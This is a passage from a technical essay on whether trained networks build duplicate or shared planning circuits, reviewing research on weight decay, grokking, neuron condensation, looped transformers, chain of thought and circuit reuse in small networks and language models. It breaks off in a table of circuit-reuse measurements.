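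Blending two good plans can also produce a bad one. If a maze has two equally short routes around an obstacle, one planner may go left and the other right. Averaging their preferences leaves neither direction favored at the first junction, and the network could then start on one route and later make a move that belongs to the other.

### The nearest fix

New training examples can raise the error again. Suppose the network is trained on mazes with one-way doors for the first time. The maze planner gets some of them wrong, but the schedule planner already handles steps that can't be undone. Sending these mazes to the schedule planner might be neater, but adjusting the maze planner is easier.

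In the example above, suppose the maze planner's strength on the new mazes is 0.9 and both translators have strength 0.01. The slope for the maze planner is then 100 times steeper than the slope for either translator, because each translator's effect is multiplied by the other's strength of 0.01. By the time gradient descent has raised the planner's strength to 1 and removed the error, the detour has grown only from 0.0001 to about 0.00012, so the network still has two planners. As before, both routes reduce the same error, and the existing planner, which starts much stronger, removes nearly all of what remains.

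The outcome could be different if training couldn't repair the maze planner, for instance because handling one-way doors took more layers than the planner had. The error would then persist, and the detour would grow by a constant percentage per training step until it was strong enough to help. Late rerouting is therefore most plausible where one planner has a limit that the other doesn't.

The nearest fix may also reuse existing parts of the network. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) studies backtracking, in which a language model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The paper compares Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't normally backtrack, with a version trained further to reason at length.

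They had both models read the same reasoning traces and averaged each model's activations from shortly before the backtracking began. Subtracting each model's overall average gave one direction per model. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.74, whereas it would be close to 0 for random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding either direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, to about the same degree, but adding either to the original model's activations didn't make it backtrack. The further training had apparently connected a new behaviour to a signal the original model already had.

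Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model, and the direction is only part of the mechanism, since it is often present when the model doesn't backtrack and sometimes absent when it does. Still, the result is a good reply to the claim that local fixes always create specialised copies. If a network was trained on mazes first and on schedules only later, the maze planner could be the nearest useful circuit to build on, and no second planner would form. The reply is weaker once both planners exist, because the nearest useful circuit for each task is then its own planner.

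### Weight decay after the task is learned

Grokking is the best-known case in which one circuit takes over from another late in training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains it as a competition between a circuit that memorises the training examples and one that computes the answers by a general method. The memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. The general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm, so weight decay gradually moves weight from the memorising circuit to the general one.

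In their theory, a memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example and a general one doesn't, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. They confirmed two predictions that follow from this. A network that had grokked went back to memorising when they continued training it on far fewer examples. When they trained a network near the critical size, it ended up in between, with 83% accuracy on new examples in one run.

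Training can therefore replace one circuit with another, but merging two planners is harder. Both of Varma's circuits receive the same inputs and contribute to the same outputs. If one becomes 1% weaker and the other 1% stronger, the answers stay correct, so weight decay can shift the balance gradually. A maze planner and a schedule planner can't gradually replace each other this way until the translators between them work.

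Two duplicate planners would also be about equally efficient, so neither would have a clear advantage. In the simplified model that Varma and colleagues analysed, the less efficient circuit either disappears or survives at reduced strength, depending on how quickly a circuit's output grows as its weights are scaled up. Equally efficient planners might both survive, as the two circuits did near the critical dataset size. Since both planners already generalise, a merger wouldn't produce the jump in test accuracy that makes grokking easy to notice.

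More recent work addresses the objection that accurate circuits have no error left to learn from. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, showed that weight decay stops the error from disappearing. It keeps shrinking the weights, so the outputs always fall slightly short of their targets. In the simplest case, with a single training example y, the shortfall settles at

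λy / (K + λ),

where λ is the strength of weight decay and K measures how strongly the output responds to a training step. As the weights shrink, so does K, and the shortfall grows. With λ = 0.01, for example, it rises from about 0.1% of the target at K = 10 to about 1% at K = 1.

This small error pulls neurons towards a few common directions, a process called condensation. In one experiment, a two-layer network with 200 neurons and large initial weights learned to fit four data points. It fitted the data closely by about pass 450, but the neurons were still widely scattered. Their sizes settled by about pass 16,000, and only then the neurons began to draw together into two tight groups, which were clearly visible by pass 80,000. Neurons in the same group respond to inputs in the same proportions, so each group works like a single neuron.

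This is a kind of merging, and it happened long after the network had learned the task. But a neuron's weights change only in response to errors on inputs that activate it, so errors on schedules don't affect a neuron that is active only on mazes. If both planners read problems in a common format, similar neurons in each might converge to the same directions. Otherwise, condensation would remove spare neurons within each planner and leave two smaller planners.

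The theory covers only two-layer networks, but Xu, Lin and colleagues saw something similar in a small transformer. Many rows of the first layer's query and key matrices aligned when they trained it with a weight decay of 0.8, eight times the usual setting for language models, but not when they trained it without weight decay.

However, *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) reports that networks with small initial weights usually begin with their neurons in a few groups, and that the number of groups grows during training. This is compatible with merging if the outcome depends on the initial weights. Neurons that start out small and similar would split up as the task requires more variety, while neurons that start out large and scattered can merge later under weight decay. Small initial weights also favour sharing in the race, so such a network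 might start with one planner and later divide it.

### Noise that draws neurons together

Estimating the slope from small batches of examples adds noise to every training step. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that this noise can make neurons identical. If two neurons in the same layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, every batch changes them in the same way, so they stay identical. When they are nearly identical, the noise in the difference between them is roughly proportional to that difference.

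Noise of this kind tends to shrink the difference. Suppose one step multiplies the difference by 1.5 and the next multiplies it by 0.5. The average factor is 1, but the two steps together reduce the difference to 0.75 of its earlier size. The same can happen when the loss pushes the neurons apart. With factors of 1.6 and 0.6, the average is 1.1, but two steps still reduce the difference to 0.96 of its earlier size. Noise can therefore merge neurons even when merging them makes the network fit its training data slightly less well.

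Chen and colleagues found large clusters of nearly identical neurons in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons, as did training for longer at a high learning rate, even after training loss and test accuracy had stopped improving. This is good evidence that ordinary training can remove duplicate neurons late in training, even when accuracy doesn't improve.

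The attraction between similar neurons is much weaker evidence about duplicate planners, because it acts only on neurons in the same layer whose incoming and outgoing weights are already close. Neurons in a maze planner take maze features as input and produce moves as output, so their weights may be far from those of the matching neurons in a schedule planner. If one planner sits a few layers later than the other, their neurons can't merge in this way. Residual connections, which add each transformer block's input to its output, make the conditions for merging even stricter.

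### Several tasks grokking in one network

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (February 2026), Yongzhong Xu trained small transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97, and in some runs also on x² + y². The tasks shared all the transformer's layers (the trunk), but each had its own output layer (the head). The two-task networks grokked after about 13,000 steps with a weight decay of 1, and after about 98,000 with 0.1. Without weight decay, they never grokked.

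The heads were nearly orthogonal throughout training, with cosine similarities between −0.08 and 0.08. Xu takes this to mean that the tasks learned separate directions for reading out their answers. But each head has 97 × 128 = 12,416 weights, and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.009 in magnitude. The similarities in the three-task networks stayed between −0.01 and 0.008, about what unrelated heads would give by chance. Since the heads were nearly orthogonal from the start, the separation didn't develop late in training. Two heads can also read different directions from either one shared computation or two separate ones.

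Xu could rebuild the final networks, which had about 300,000 weights, from their starting weights and roughly four to eight directions of change, and argues that the tasks overlap in these directions and don't require separate circuits. However, a single direction can change every weight, including the weights of two circuits that have nothing in common, so the small number of directions doesn't show how many circuits the network ended up with.

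Xu's follow-up, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), looked for reuse more directly. Since x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, a network could compute x² + y² using what it learned for the other two tasks. Xu measured which inputs were most sensitive to the main directions of learning. For x² + y², the pattern resembled that of addition more closely when the network learned all three tasks together than when it learned x² + y² alone. This suggests that the network reused its machinery for addition, though Xu leaves the general claim as a conjecture.

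These networks are tiny. The largest in a companion study, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), had 2.2 million weights. Addition, multiplication and sums of squares are also different operations, so the experiments test whether a network reuses parts, not whether it merges duplicates. A direct test would start with a network that already had two working copies of one planner, one for each task. It would continue training the network on both tasks and temporarily remove each copy at regular intervals to see whether the other task now depends on it.

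## Can one set of weights serve every step of a search?

Most search algorithms repeat one step many times. A*, for example, looks at the neighbours of the most promising point it has reached so far, then repeats. A programmer writes the step once and puts it in a loop, so the program stays short however long the search runs. Many neural networks have no loop, so a ten-step search may need ten copies of the step, and two tasks that need a planner at different depths in the network may need two planners.

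### The no-loop objection

evhub (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, argued that larger networks can find simpler solutions than smaller ones. evhub is the forum name of Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. If larger networks do find simpler solutions, the case for search as a compact solution gets stronger as networks grow.

A later comment on the essay objected that a search algorithm is compact only in a language that has loops. A plain feedforward network uses each weight once per pass, so every iteration of the search needs its own weights. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* develops this objection and adds that gradient descent has no way to coordinate distant layers, so it would be a coincidence if many layers learned the same step. Evolution has an advantage here because one mutation can build a structure that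 acts repeatedly.

Suppose one step of a search takes two layers and 0.1 million weights. Ten steps then take 20 layers and 1.0 million weights, the size of the planner in the earlier weight count. Nine tenths of that planner would be copies of its first step, even if it served only one task.

The point about learning is weaker than the point about size. A layer that improves a partial answer lowers the loss whether or not other layers do the same, so training can reward each step separately. In the discussion below the essay, commenters also pointed out that attention is already close to one useful step, a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input lists examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and the network has to fit a rule y = w·x and apply it to a new x. Starting from w = 0, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the prediction for x to

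η(y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + …).

A simplified attention head computes the same kind of sum. It compares the current position with each earlier one and adds up their values, weighting each by how well its position matches. One head could therefore carry out one step, and a stack of layers could carry out several.

The essay's writer withdrew the argument because of this result but later reinstated it, reasoning that the result came from simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems. Either way, each layer in the stack would have its own copy of the step.

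### Parallel uses and successive uses

A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so it uses each weight a thousand times on a thousand-token input. But these uses happen in parallel. At each position, layer 12 takes in layer 11's output from that position and earlier ones, and it can't use layer 12's output from any position. A chain of dependent steps within one pass therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the input is.

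If a plan depends on the lengths of five corridors, one set of weights can measure all five at different positions. But if each measurement depends on the previous one, the network needs new layers for each measurement.

This limits johnswentworth's argument from recursion, in which a planner that divides a problem into parts can call itself to solve them. Suppose a network has to schedule a driver's deliveries, and the time each delivery takes depends on the shortest route through a maze. The network has to find the routes before it can schedule the deliveries. If a planner in layers 11 to 20 finds the routes, the scheduling has to happen above layer 20, where the network can't use that planner's weights. It needs a second planner there, however general the first one is.

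Separate tasks can run into the same problem. Let r be the layer at which a task's problem is ready for planning, n the layer by which the task needs its plan, and p the number of layers the planner takes. One planner can serve several tasks only if

(largest r) + p ≤ (smallest n).

Suppose a network has the information it needs to plan a maze route by layer 5 and must have the plan by layer 40. For schedules, the information is ready at layer 10 and the plan is due by layer 45. If the planner takes 25 layers, a single planner can handle both by running from layer 10 to layer 35. The maze information stays in the transformer's running total for five extra layers, which does little harm. But if the schedule information isn't ready until layer 20, the shared planner finishes at layer 45, five layers too late for mazes.

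Training might avoid this by learning to read schedules in fewer layers, so two tasks with awkward timing don't strictly require a duplicate circuit. But a problem that needs two plans one after the other, like the driver's, does require one if the network has to solve it in a single pass and has no shortcut.

### Looking up two facts in a row

The clearest experimental case of forced duplication involves recalling facts rather than planning. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and on combinations of two such facts, such as the year Barack's wife was born. There were 40,000 facts, 20 about each of 2,000 entities. The researchers trained the network on every fact individually, but used only 95% of the facts to make the 273,600 training combinations.

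The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got nearly all new combinations right if they used facts it had seen in other combinations. Its accuracy on combinations of the facts kept apart was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues found the reason by reading the network's intermediate states and swapping activations between runs. The layers up to the fifth look up the first fact and hold the middle entity (Michelle). The layers above look up the second fact. They have no access to the facts stored in the lower layers, so they need their own copies, and training doesn't encourage a copy of a fact that never comes second in a question. For the facts kept apart, the network correctly found the middle entity, but its upper layers had no copy of the second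 fact.

The number of facts each solution stores is a rough measure of the resources it needs. For reused layers, we count the facts assuming that the layers keep a single store.

| Solution | Facts and combinations stored | New combinations of familiar pairs' facts | Combinations of facts kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every combination | 313,600 | fails | fails |
| Two lookups in separate layers | up to 78,000 | succeeds | fails |
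| Two lookups in reused layers | 40,000 | succeeds | succeeds |

Weight decay was at the usual 0.1, and stronger decay made the network move from the first solution to the second sooner. Weight decay therefore did push the network towards a more economical circuit, and by this count it removed about three quarters of what the network had stored. It still left up to 38,000 facts in duplicate, because no setting of the weights in an ordinary transformer lets an upper layer look up facts in a lower layer's weights.

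Another task in the same study shows that the order of the lookups matters. Working out which of two people is older requires two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. The network learned to look up both ages at once in its lower layers, from one store, and it could also compare people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison.

Wang and colleagues then forced the last four layers to use the same weights as the first four. The network could now combine the facts that had been kept apart, but it learned these combinations much later than the others. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* on a dataset of the same size. A block of four layers, run twice, solved combinations that an ordinary eight-layer transformer never solved, although both did the same amount of computation. Running the block four times cut the training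 needed from about 7,000 passes over the data to about 2,000. This fits the earlier argument that weights used more often learn faster, since every run of the block sends an error signal to the same weights. However, the extra depth could also have helped.

An upper copy may also be unable to use the lower layers' output. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes this failure as the deeper layers not having learned to treat the middle entity as the start of another lookup. It also reports that, on familiar facts, a transformer with shared weights follows the same route before and after grokking, and that late training mostly brings memorised facts into that route. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had inferred that their network mostly skipped the first lookup before it grokked. If the route does form before grokking, a shared routine could develop early and be applied to more facts later,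 which is easier than merging two finished routines.

Duplicate planners at different depths could fail in a similar way. If training taught the lower copy to handle one-way doors, the upper copy would learn nothing from it. But the gap between the copies would probably be smaller than it is for facts. Each copy has to learn every invented fact separately because none can be deduced from another, whereas a planner follows a rule that a second copy could learn from a limited number of examples.

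### Networks with a loop

Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, feeding each result back in as the next input. The no-loop objection does not apply to them, and a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban is one of the best-studied learned planners. This kind of weight sharing tends to produce general-purpose parts. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) reviews networks that repeat one module in many places, such as one controller for every limb of a robot. Repeating a module of M weights in N places requires only M weights instead of N × M. The repeated module usually became a generalist that changed its role according to its input, though the review found little theory to explain why.

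A looped transformer brings the same idea to language models by running a block of layers several times:

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾),

where h⁽ʳ⁾ is the network's state after r runs and f is the block. In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained such networks on longer and longer chains of lookups. This resembles following a route through a graph, although the question names every turn, so the network has nothing to choose. An earlier study, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), had found that ordinary transformers can learn such chains only with a lot of training data, and Kohli and colleagues note that the number of layers limits how long the chains can be.

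A four-layer block run eight times learned to follow chains of up to 16 lookups, or one lookup for every two layers. Without further training, it solved chains of up to 24 when the block was run more times. Another network, whose number of runs varied during training, needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of four lookups, but very few more steps to reach 19. A network that learned each lookup separately would have needed much more training for each extra one, so this is good evidence that the network had learned one lookup step and was reusing it.

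The loop also has to stop at the right time. In all the networks, confidence in the right answer rose to a peak and then fell as the loop continued, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. They had more success with a rule that stopped the loop once the answer was stable and confidence in it was high. A planner shared between mazes and schedules would need a stopping rule that worked for both.

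### What looping costs

If the layers of an ordinary language model mostly did the same computation, developers could replace them with a loop and lose very little performance. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) allows a rough estimate of the loss. It compares an ordinary 20-layer model with one billion weights to a looped model of the same width that runs two layers once, the next four layers four times, and a final two layers once. The looped model has about 410 million weights and performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but it takes as much compute per training step as the billion-weight model.

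In the billion-weight model, each group of four layers has about 200 million weights. The layers that run once account for another 200 million, so the looped block contributes as much as 380 million ordinary weights would. Running one block four times is therefore equivalent to having about 1.9 separate blocks. That is clearly more than one, so some of the work repeats, but well short of four.

Other comparisons follow the same pattern. In *CHASE* (2026), looping improved text prediction when the number of weights was fixed, but an ordinary 24-layer model predicted text best among models that used the same amount of computation. The looped models' average scores on other tasks were about as good, and sometimes better. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), Ouro, a family of looped language models, matches ordinary models two to three times its size. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped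 model beat an ordinary one with the same number of weights on all 12 benchmarks. The looped model came within about a point of a model with 2.7 times as many weights on mathematics and reading comprehension, but trailed that model on general knowledge and common sense. The larger model needed no more computation to run than the looped one, and less to train.

Knowledge probably suffers most because a network's capacity for facts depends on how many weights it has, not on how often it runs them. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, in which looped models favoured reasoning at the expense of memorisation.

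Looping doesn't help with every task that involves several steps. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compared a 12-layer model with four-layer models looped up to 12 times. Looping six times raised the score on a grammar test from 63.77 to 69.38, using twice the computation of the 12-layer model. But on entity tracking, which means following changes to the things a text describes, the looped models scored between 13.10 and 17.52, while the 12-layer model scored 38.66. With a different training mix, the model looped six times scored 28.66 on entity tracking and the 12-layer model scored 22.87. A planner also has to keep track of a changing situation, so these results count somewhat against the idea that a loop is all a planner needs.

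### Does a loop help two planners merge?

With a looped block, depth no longer prevents a late problem from using an earlier circuit. If the block contains a planner, a problem that isn't ready in time for one run can use the planner on the next, so the same weights can work out the driver's routes and then the delivery order.

But a loop can also make merging two tasks' planners less worthwhile. In the example of a ten-step search, looping shrinks each planner from 1.0 million weights to 0.1 million, because it needs only one copy of the step. If each translator has 0.2 million weights, two separate looped planners use 0.2 million weights in total, while one shared looped planner with two translators uses 0.5 million. Without the loop, two separate planners use 2.0 million and a shared planner with two translators uses 1.4 million. Unless looping also shrinks the translators, it removes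 most of the reason to merge the planners by removing the duplicates within each one.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce reusable layers by itself. *Closing the Loop* repeatedly ran the layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open language model trained without loops, and found that the extra runs didn't improve its answers. The model was then trained further with loops, using a learned number to mix the original input back in before each run and a smoother rule for scoring the answer at each possible exit. On most benchmarks, it then beat a copy given the same extra training without loops. Much of what the layers had learned was therefore reusable once the developers added a loop, which gradient descent can't add to a network.

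Weight decay is no substitute, because it doesn't pull similar layers towards each other. According to Kohli and colleagues, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* adds a separate penalty that does this for chosen layers, and this balanced reasoning and recall better than full looping.

### Search written out in text

Most language models already have a loop outside the network, because each token they write becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, can send results from its last layer back to its first. In the lookup example, once the model has written "Michelle", its lower layers can look up her year of birth in the same store that supplied her name. A 50-layer model that writes 200 tokens can carry out up to 10,000 layers of computation in sequence.

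*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* treats a chain of thought as a looped model that produces one token per loop, and proves that a looped transformer can in theory simulate a chain of thought. But the tokens carry much less information between loops than a looped transformer's hidden state does. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. Later tokens can also read the activations of earlier ones, but only from the layers below, so this gives the model memory but no extra depth. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) avoids the token bottleneck by repeatedly refining a fixed set of hidden states, so the model doesn't have to put every step into words.

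Writing out a search could reduce the pressure on a model to learn a planner inside a single forward pass. If the text holds the partial plan, each pass only has to propose or check the next step. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search is already a poor use of the fixed computation in a pass. Writing lets the model use more computation by spreading the search over many passes.

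Models still face pressure to plan within a single forward pass because of the order in which they learn. Wang and colleagues point out that models acquire their core abilities during large-scale pretraining, when they predict existing text and can't write out their own reasoning. Any planning that helps predict the next token has to happen within the pass. Any planners that form during pretraining are already in place when later training teaches the model to reason in writing.

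Wang and colleagues also compared written search with knowledge stored in the weights. The task was to compare the ages of two people when the data gave neither age, only comparisons with other people. A solver had to find two intermediate people who linked the pair. The data contained more than 50 facts about each person in the question and more than 900 about each intermediate. Random guessing would score 33.3%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 31.3% when reasoning in writing over a retrieved selection of the facts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 11.3% with all the facts in its input. A small transformer trained at length on the facts scored 99.3% in a single pass.

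Those two language models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models search in text. The small transformer's method is more informative. It worked out and stored most of the missing ages during training, so it could answer a question by looking up two numbers and comparing them instead of searching. A network may therefore need neither a written search nor an internal planner for a fixed set of problems.

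The search a model writes out in text might also be the shared routine itself. A model can list options in words, compare them and choose one, whether it is working on a maze or a schedule. A new goal in the prompt changes what it looks for. The model and its text together then amount to a retargetable search, even if no circuit inside the network does. Training still affects which goals the model will accept, so its motivation doesn't come only from the prompt. The backtracking signal that Ward and colleagues found gives this view some support, because a general signal to try something else is a part of search that many tasks could share.

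Different tasks could still use different circuits to produce their steps. One circuit might propose the next move in a maze and another the next job in a schedule, with the text storing intermediate results for both. Writing out the steps would let each circuit be reused throughout its own task, but it wouldn't make the tasks share a circuit. Disabling the units that propose maze moves while the model writes out a schedule would help show whether the two tasks share one.

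## Do trained networks reuse circuits across tasks?

Researchers have looked for shared circuits in networks from small ones that do arithmetic to a language model with 70 billion weights. The small networks often learned the same function twice, while the language models reuse some of their parts across very different tasks. The experiments involve adding numbers, drawing pictures, copying words and picking items from a list. A planner might need to do some of these tasks too, but none of the experiments tests search directly.

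### The same sum twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output a + b and c + d. Each sum keeps only its last two digits, so 47 + 85 gives 32. The two sums have separate input and output units, but the operation is the same and the numbers are drawn in the same way, so one adder with suitable connections could do both.

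To find the weights each sum depends on, they froze the trained network and attached an on-off switch to every weight. They then trained only the switches, with a penalty for leaving weights on, until the network could do the first sum with few unneeded weights still on. Reversing all the switches turns off the weights that were kept and turns on the rest. If both sums depended on one adder, the network would then fail at both.

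The researchers tested a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A feedforward network can't use one adder for two problems at once, so they gave it one pair of numbers at a time and set the other inputs to zero. They trained LSTMs both with one pair at a time and with both pairs at once. Random guessing would give 1% accuracy.

| Network | Weights removed | First sum correct | Second sum correct |
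|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | first sum's | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | second sum's | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | first sum's | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | second sum's | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | first sum's | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | second sum's | 99% | 3% |

Both kinds of network had therefore learned two nearly independent adders. An LSTM has a loop and could have run one adder twice, so the lack of a loop can't explain why both learned two. The feedforward network still got 20% of the first sums right after losing the weights for them, so the switches had probably left out some spare weights that could also compute them.

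In another experiment, the networks had to add or multiply the same two numbers, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. The two operations differ but use the same input and output units. The networks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them. Comparing the two experiments, Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on whether tasks use the same input and output units than on whether their operations are similar.

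They suggest that the obstacle is routing. To reuse one adder, a network has to bring c and d to the units that normally receive a and b, in the same format, and then send the answer somewhere else. It can only move numbers by multiplying them by weights, which usually changes their format. Weights that move data without altering it would need a special structure, which seems hard for the networks to learn. Weight decay may not help much, since in the earlier chain calculation, sharing a circuit between separate inputs and outputs lowered the penalty only when the circuit had more than two layers.

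More recent work fits this explanation. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), researchers trained one network on several tasks and extracted the parts that add, multiply and square. They specified how to connect these parts to compute a(a + b), either by adding a and b and multiplying the sum by a, or by adding a² and ab. The parts could be used in these new combinations without retraining, so the network had lacked the routing, which the researchers supplied.

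Csordás and colleagues also tried a series of tasks in which almost everything could be reused. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a new way. A network that has learned one scrambling needs only a new first layer to handle another, so they reset that layer for every task. They froze the weights used for earlier tasks but left them available for later ones. The network mostly learned new tasks with free weights, and began sharing old weights only when a layer ran out of free ones, which happened first in the small output layer.

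When the switches for old weights started with an 88% chance of being on, against 27% for unused weights, the later layers shared many weights across tasks. A shared solution was therefore available, but training didn't tend to reach it without that initial bias. However, the old weights were frozen and couldn't adjust to a new task, while the unused ones could, so this design makes reuse harder than ordinary training on a mixture of tasks does.

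Csordás and colleagues also found signs of duplication in a transformer trained to turn commands such as "jump twice" into a list of moves. They trained the network on all kinds of command, then identified the weights it needed for a subset that left out certain combinations. If the network applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, those weights should also have handled the missing combinations. But accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply in both the transformer and an LSTM, which suggests that the networks had weights specific to particular combinations.

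These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn one function twice even when the two uses are identical. They are weaker evidence about whether the copies merge late in training, because Csordás and colleagues stopped training the addition networks once they had converged. In Xu, Lin and colleagues' condensation experiment, neurons became more similar long after the network had fitted its data. The addition task also never pairs one sum's inputs with the other's outputs, and Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts only a small early advantage for sharing in such a case.

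### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that this kind of duplication is widespread. They propose that networks trained by gradient descent towards a fixed objective tend to have fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured when disconnected mechanisms handle the same concept in different contexts, much like duplicate circuits. It is entangled when features that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the leaves in the background.

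Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's response to every possible input. Plotting a hidden neuron's activity at each pixel gives a similar picture for that neuron.

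One of these evolved networks draws a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a randomly initialized network with an equivalent architecture to draw the same skull. The two outputs look the same. In the evolved network, the hidden neurons' pictures become symmetrical in the early layers and stay that way, so both halves of the face come largely from one computation. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network can adjust the mouth or make the skull wink, but changing one in the trained network distorts the whole image.

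Sharing here could require a translator of only one neuron. If a neuron gives the same output at equal distances to the left and right of centre, every neuron that depends only on it and on vertical position will also be symmetrical. The trained network had the same architecture as the evolved one, so it could have used the same shortcut. Its failure to share is therefore fairly striking, because the resources needed for routing can't explain it.

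But the comparison favours the evolved network, because the target was a picture it already drew. Visitors chose pictures over many generations, which may also have favoured networks where small changes give sensible variations. Kumar and colleagues describe the setting as a toy domain and don't claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations.

Kumar and colleagues' example from a language model is less convincing. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-3 used different algorithms for different objects. It could also have used one adder and made a mistake in turning the animal sentence into numbers. Finding the units that add pencils and removing them during the animal question would help distinguish these explanations.

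In a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) look for ways to make gradient descent produce more unified representations. They train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the main network's activations through a very narrow layer and then reconstruct them. They add the reconstruction error to the main network's loss, so the main network has to solve its task with activations that are easy to compress. They also rescale the activations before compressing them, so that making them smaller doesn't reduce the error.

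The autoencoder trains only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise, it would learn to reproduce the irregular ones too, and training would push the main network less strongly to change them.

On a butterfly image from Picbreeder, the best runs had more symmetrical neurons than ordinary training produced, although results varied with the random starting weights. One of the successful networks also had many neurons that did nearly the same thing. Two identical planners produce patterns that are easy to compress together, so a penalty of this kind might make duplicates more alike without removing them. The ordinary network was trained without weight decay or any other regularisation, so this comparison can't show whether weight decay would have removed its duplicates.

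Sheppard and colleagues also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97. With weight decay, adding the autoencoder reduced the median time to grok from 98,000 training steps to 8,000. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs hadn't grokked when training ended after 4 million steps. An autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped in some versions, so part of the gain may come simply from limiting how much the activations can vary. Because the network had only one task, these results show how fast it found a general method but not whether it would merge two copies of one.

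### The same attention heads in two tasks

Language models provide more evidence of reuse. Merullo and colleagues found the 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, by tracing how attention heads affect each other. In the first task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it has to answer "Matthew". One group of heads detects that Robert appears twice. A second group, the inhibition heads, uses this to steer later heads, called mover heads, away from Robert. The mover heads then copy the remaining name.

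In the second task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the pencil's colour. Heads that detect repetition match the pencil in the question to the pencil in the list. Another group then directs the mover heads to that object, and the mover heads copy a colour. The two circuits contain 32 heads in total. They share 25, while four are used only in the names task and three only in the colours task.

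GPT-2 Medium named the right colour 49.6% of the time, although it always chose one of the three colours in the list. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all three colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%. When they also redirected a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, accuracy reached 93.7%.

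The higher accuracy was expected, because the researchers had given the heads information about which colours were wrong. The more useful result is that the mover heads then attended less to those colours, just as they attend less to the wrong name in the first task. So the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works for both tasks, even though the model doesn't normally use it well for colours. This is stronger evidence of shared computation than a count of shared heads.

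Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads fail on colours because the information about which object to look for arrives too late. If so, the failure is an example of the timing problem from the previous section.

### Components and neurons give different answers

Li and Subramani found that language models can use many of the same attention heads and MLPs even for unrelated tasks. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights on six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic, finding who receives a gift and answering science questions.

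For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the example's circuit was the 10% of the model's parts estimated to contribute most to the answer. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the fraction of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. It was calculated once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the parts, and once with individual neurons.

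They also measured how specific each circuit was to its task. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap close to zero means the addition circuit is no more important for addition than the other tasks' circuits are.

| Measurement | Heads and MLPs | Individual neurons |
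|---|---|---|
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 3.9% |
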